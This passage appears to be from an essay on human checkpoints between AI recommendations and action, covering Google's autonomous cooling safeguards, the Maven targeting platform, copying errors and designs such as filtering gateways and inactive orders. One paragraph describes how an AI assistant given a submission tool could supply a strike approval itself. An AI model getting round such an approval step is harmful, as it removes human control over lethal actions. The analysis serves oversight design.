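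Google's data centres are a clearer example of a company dropping the manual step, because the developers explained why they did it. In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind built software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and human operators checked and applied them. Google said this cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use* (2016).

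Two years later the software was applying the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the load over more machines. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the work.

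The new system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If each reading led to a new recommendation that took an operator three minutes to check and apply, the work would take more than 14 hours a day.

After each reading, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the best one that satisfies a list of safety limits. It sends this action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against limits of its own before carrying it out. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

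- The software discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- Both the cloud software and the local system check each action.
- The two stay in constant communication.
- A monitor watches continuously for breaches of the safety limits.
- After a breach, the system automatically goes to a neutral state.
- It changes over gradually, to avoid sudden jumps.
- Conventional rules take over whenever the AI is off.
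- Operators can override the AI at any time.

None of these is a break point, because no person authorises a particular action. The arrangement is pre-authorisation with a good fallback. It suits cooling well because instruments can measure whether a server room is too hot, and the plant already ran on the old rules before the AI was installed.

The savings from direct control grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent after nine months, compared with performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao credit the growth to more training data. They also kept the software within a narrower range of settings for safety, which gave up some energy savings. Direct control clearly saved Google's operators time, but these numbers don't show that removing them saved any energy. The figure reported while operators were still involved was higher, but it was a maximum and the later one an average,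 so the two aren't really comparable.

Gamble and Gao also expected to widen the permitted range as the technology matured. If the limits replaced the operator, widening them deserves the same scrutiny as removing the operator did, and it is much easier to do unnoticed.

Heavier industry has moved the same way. In 2025 the Japanese company Yokogawa announced that its AI agents were controlling part of the gas treatment at Fadhili, a Saudi Aramco gas plant, through the plant's existing control system.

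### Errors that the gap itself causes

On 5 December 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, was directing strikes on a Taliban position. According to a Washington Post account from March 2002, the controller had worked out the target's coordinates on a handheld GPS receiver when the battery died. With a new battery, the receiver restarted showing its own position, as designed. The controller didn't realise this and passed those coordinates to a B-52. The bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies.

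The person between the receiver and the bomber gave no protection because their job at that moment was to copy numbers. An integrated system could have kept the target's coordinates through the change of battery. It could also have compared the aim point with the positions of friendly troops, which Maven shows on the same map as the targets. That comparison is the useful part of integration here, since a plain data link from the receiver to the aircraft would only have delivered the wrong coordinates faster.

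Copying also causes routine problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that air planners build their target lists in spreadsheets and slides. Classification rules and poor communications often force different headquarters to edit separate copies. If one office moves a building to the no-strike list, another office using last night's copy may still plan to bomb it.

Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. Suppose that a target passes through eight systems, so that staff retype its two coordinates seven times, and that they get one number in 1,000 wrong. The chance of at least one error is

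1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 percent

That is seven wrong orders a day at 500 targets a day, the average in the first days of the Iran campaign. Many would be harmless. In the northing from the earlier strike order, 4283170, a wrong last digit moves the aim point by nine metres at most, and a wrong first digit moves it by at least a thousand kilometres, so somebody should notice. The dangerous mistakes are in the middle digits, where one wrong digit can move the strike from a launcher to a village.

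Typing errors occur one at a time, but a faulty conversion in a joined system that puts every point 100 metres too far north spoils all 500 orders, and no clerk is retyping the numbers who might notice. This is a weak argument for retyping, because tired clerks rarely notice errors, but a headquarters that removes the clerks should add an automatic comparison with an independent source.

### How a joined system loses its barrier

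A gap between two systems won't last if it exists only because their software is incompatible. The U.S. Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven* describes an aviation unit whose route-planning software couldn't communicate with Maven. Soldiers and Palantir's engineers worked for months to transfer the routes, and succeeded by publishing them through a third system that Maven could read. This was sensible and, as far as anyone knows, harmless. But people who are good at their jobs will also bridge a gap meant as a safeguard, unless somebody has told them what it is for.

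A stolen or shared login can also bypass the separation between advice and action. When analysis and execution run on separate systems, a stolen password for one doesn't open the other. A merged platform with a single login loses that protection unless approval needs a separate credential. Maven can restrict what people see according to their role, so 100,000 people can have accounts without all being able to order a strike. But someone without that authority could still use a colonel's session left open on a shared workstation, or an account that everyone at a duty desk uses because logging out takes too long.

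Prefilled orders weaken the barrier between advice and authority without breaking any rule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven keep an up-to-date draft order for ammunition, ready for a commander to review and send at any moment. This is a fine idea for ammunition, but a strike order prepared this way would always be one click from release, and refusing it would take more effort than sending it. Like the list of fifty targets, the draft would have to stop updating when the commander opened it.

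AI agents add a newer risk. CSIS describes one part of Maven that gives users assistants "equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools", and another for building functions around language models without writing code. A tool here is an action the assistant may take, such as searching a database or filling in a form. A sergeant who is tired of copying an assistant's draft fire orders into the next window might give it a tool for submitting them. The change would take a minute and would not show on an organisation chart. If the approval step checks only that the request came from the sergeant's account, the assistant could then supply the approval itself.

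Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also think that officers, who learned through painful experience to double-check what they receive, may stop doing so if they believe the system already cross-checks everything. They expect leaders who see how quickly the software moves data to underestimate how many people and how much time the judgements still need.

### Designs in between

A *filtering gateway*, which military engineers call a guard, joins two separate networks but lets only certain messages through. In the example of the forty pumps, an AI program in an office building recommends the settings, and the gateway accepts only messages containing a pump number and a speed. It checks that the pump exists, that the speed is within limits, and that the change since the last setting is at most two percentage points. It then writes a new message to send on, so that nothing hidden in the original gets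 across. Google's local control system similarly checks instructions from the cloud.

A pump limited to changes of two points every five minutes can still change by 24 points in an hour, so the gateway also needs an hourly limit. Somebody has to write and test rules for every type of message, which delays each new feature. Free text is harder to check. An air tasking order, the document that assigns a day's flights, has a rigid format for machines to read, so a gateway could compare every target in it with the no-strike list. The special instructions that go with it are often written for people, and no simple filter could identify the dangerous paragraphs. Checking content also doesn't show whether anyone decided to send the message, so for a strike the gateway would have to check signatures too.

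With a *read-only copy*, the analysis program receives the plant's data through a one-way link and can't send anything back. Engineers can try a new model without first checking how it might affect the machinery. But operators have to retype any recommendation they accept, and the copy goes out of date between updates. If it updates every six hours, a clinic that loses its backup generator just after an update will still look safe to disconnect for nearly six hours. Operators should therefore check the live data before acting, and the screen should prominently show the copy's age.

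The third design is an *inactive order*. The software writes the whole order in a fixed format, and the order passes unchanged into the execution system. It has no effect until an approver releases it there, using a credential that the analysis side has never held. Nobody has to retype coordinates, and the approver's signature can cover exactly what arrived. As with any prefilled order, the weakness is that the approver has little left to do.

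| Design | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering gateway | Fixed limits on what the analysis side can send | Rules for every message type, no free text, and no human decision unless the gateway demands proof of one |
| Read-only copy | No route from the analysis to the machinery | Retyping, and advice based on old data |
| Inactive order | A separate human decision, without copying errors | An order that is easy to release unread |

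For actions like strikes, the inactive order looks like the best of these options because it keeps most of the benefits of integration. If each of the seven transfers in the earlier example takes two minutes, copying the data for 500 targets a day takes about 117 hours, or about 15 people working eight-hour shifts. An inactive order saves all of that labour and leaves the approval step unchanged. An army can therefore cut staff without letting the analysis platform release weapons, as long as it doesn't cut the approvers too.

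Some of the saved time could go to a deliberate manual check. Before seeing the order, the approver would mark the target on a recent picture from a separate source, and the execution system would keep the order inactive if the marked point and the order's coordinates were more than, say, 50 metres apart. Data-entry firms use the same method when two clerks type the same form and a program compares the results. The check would catch a mistyped digit, a faulty conversion, or a receiver that had reset to its owner's position. It wouldn't catch a school mislabelled as a barracks in both the picture and the order, and it would add perhaps a minute to each strike.
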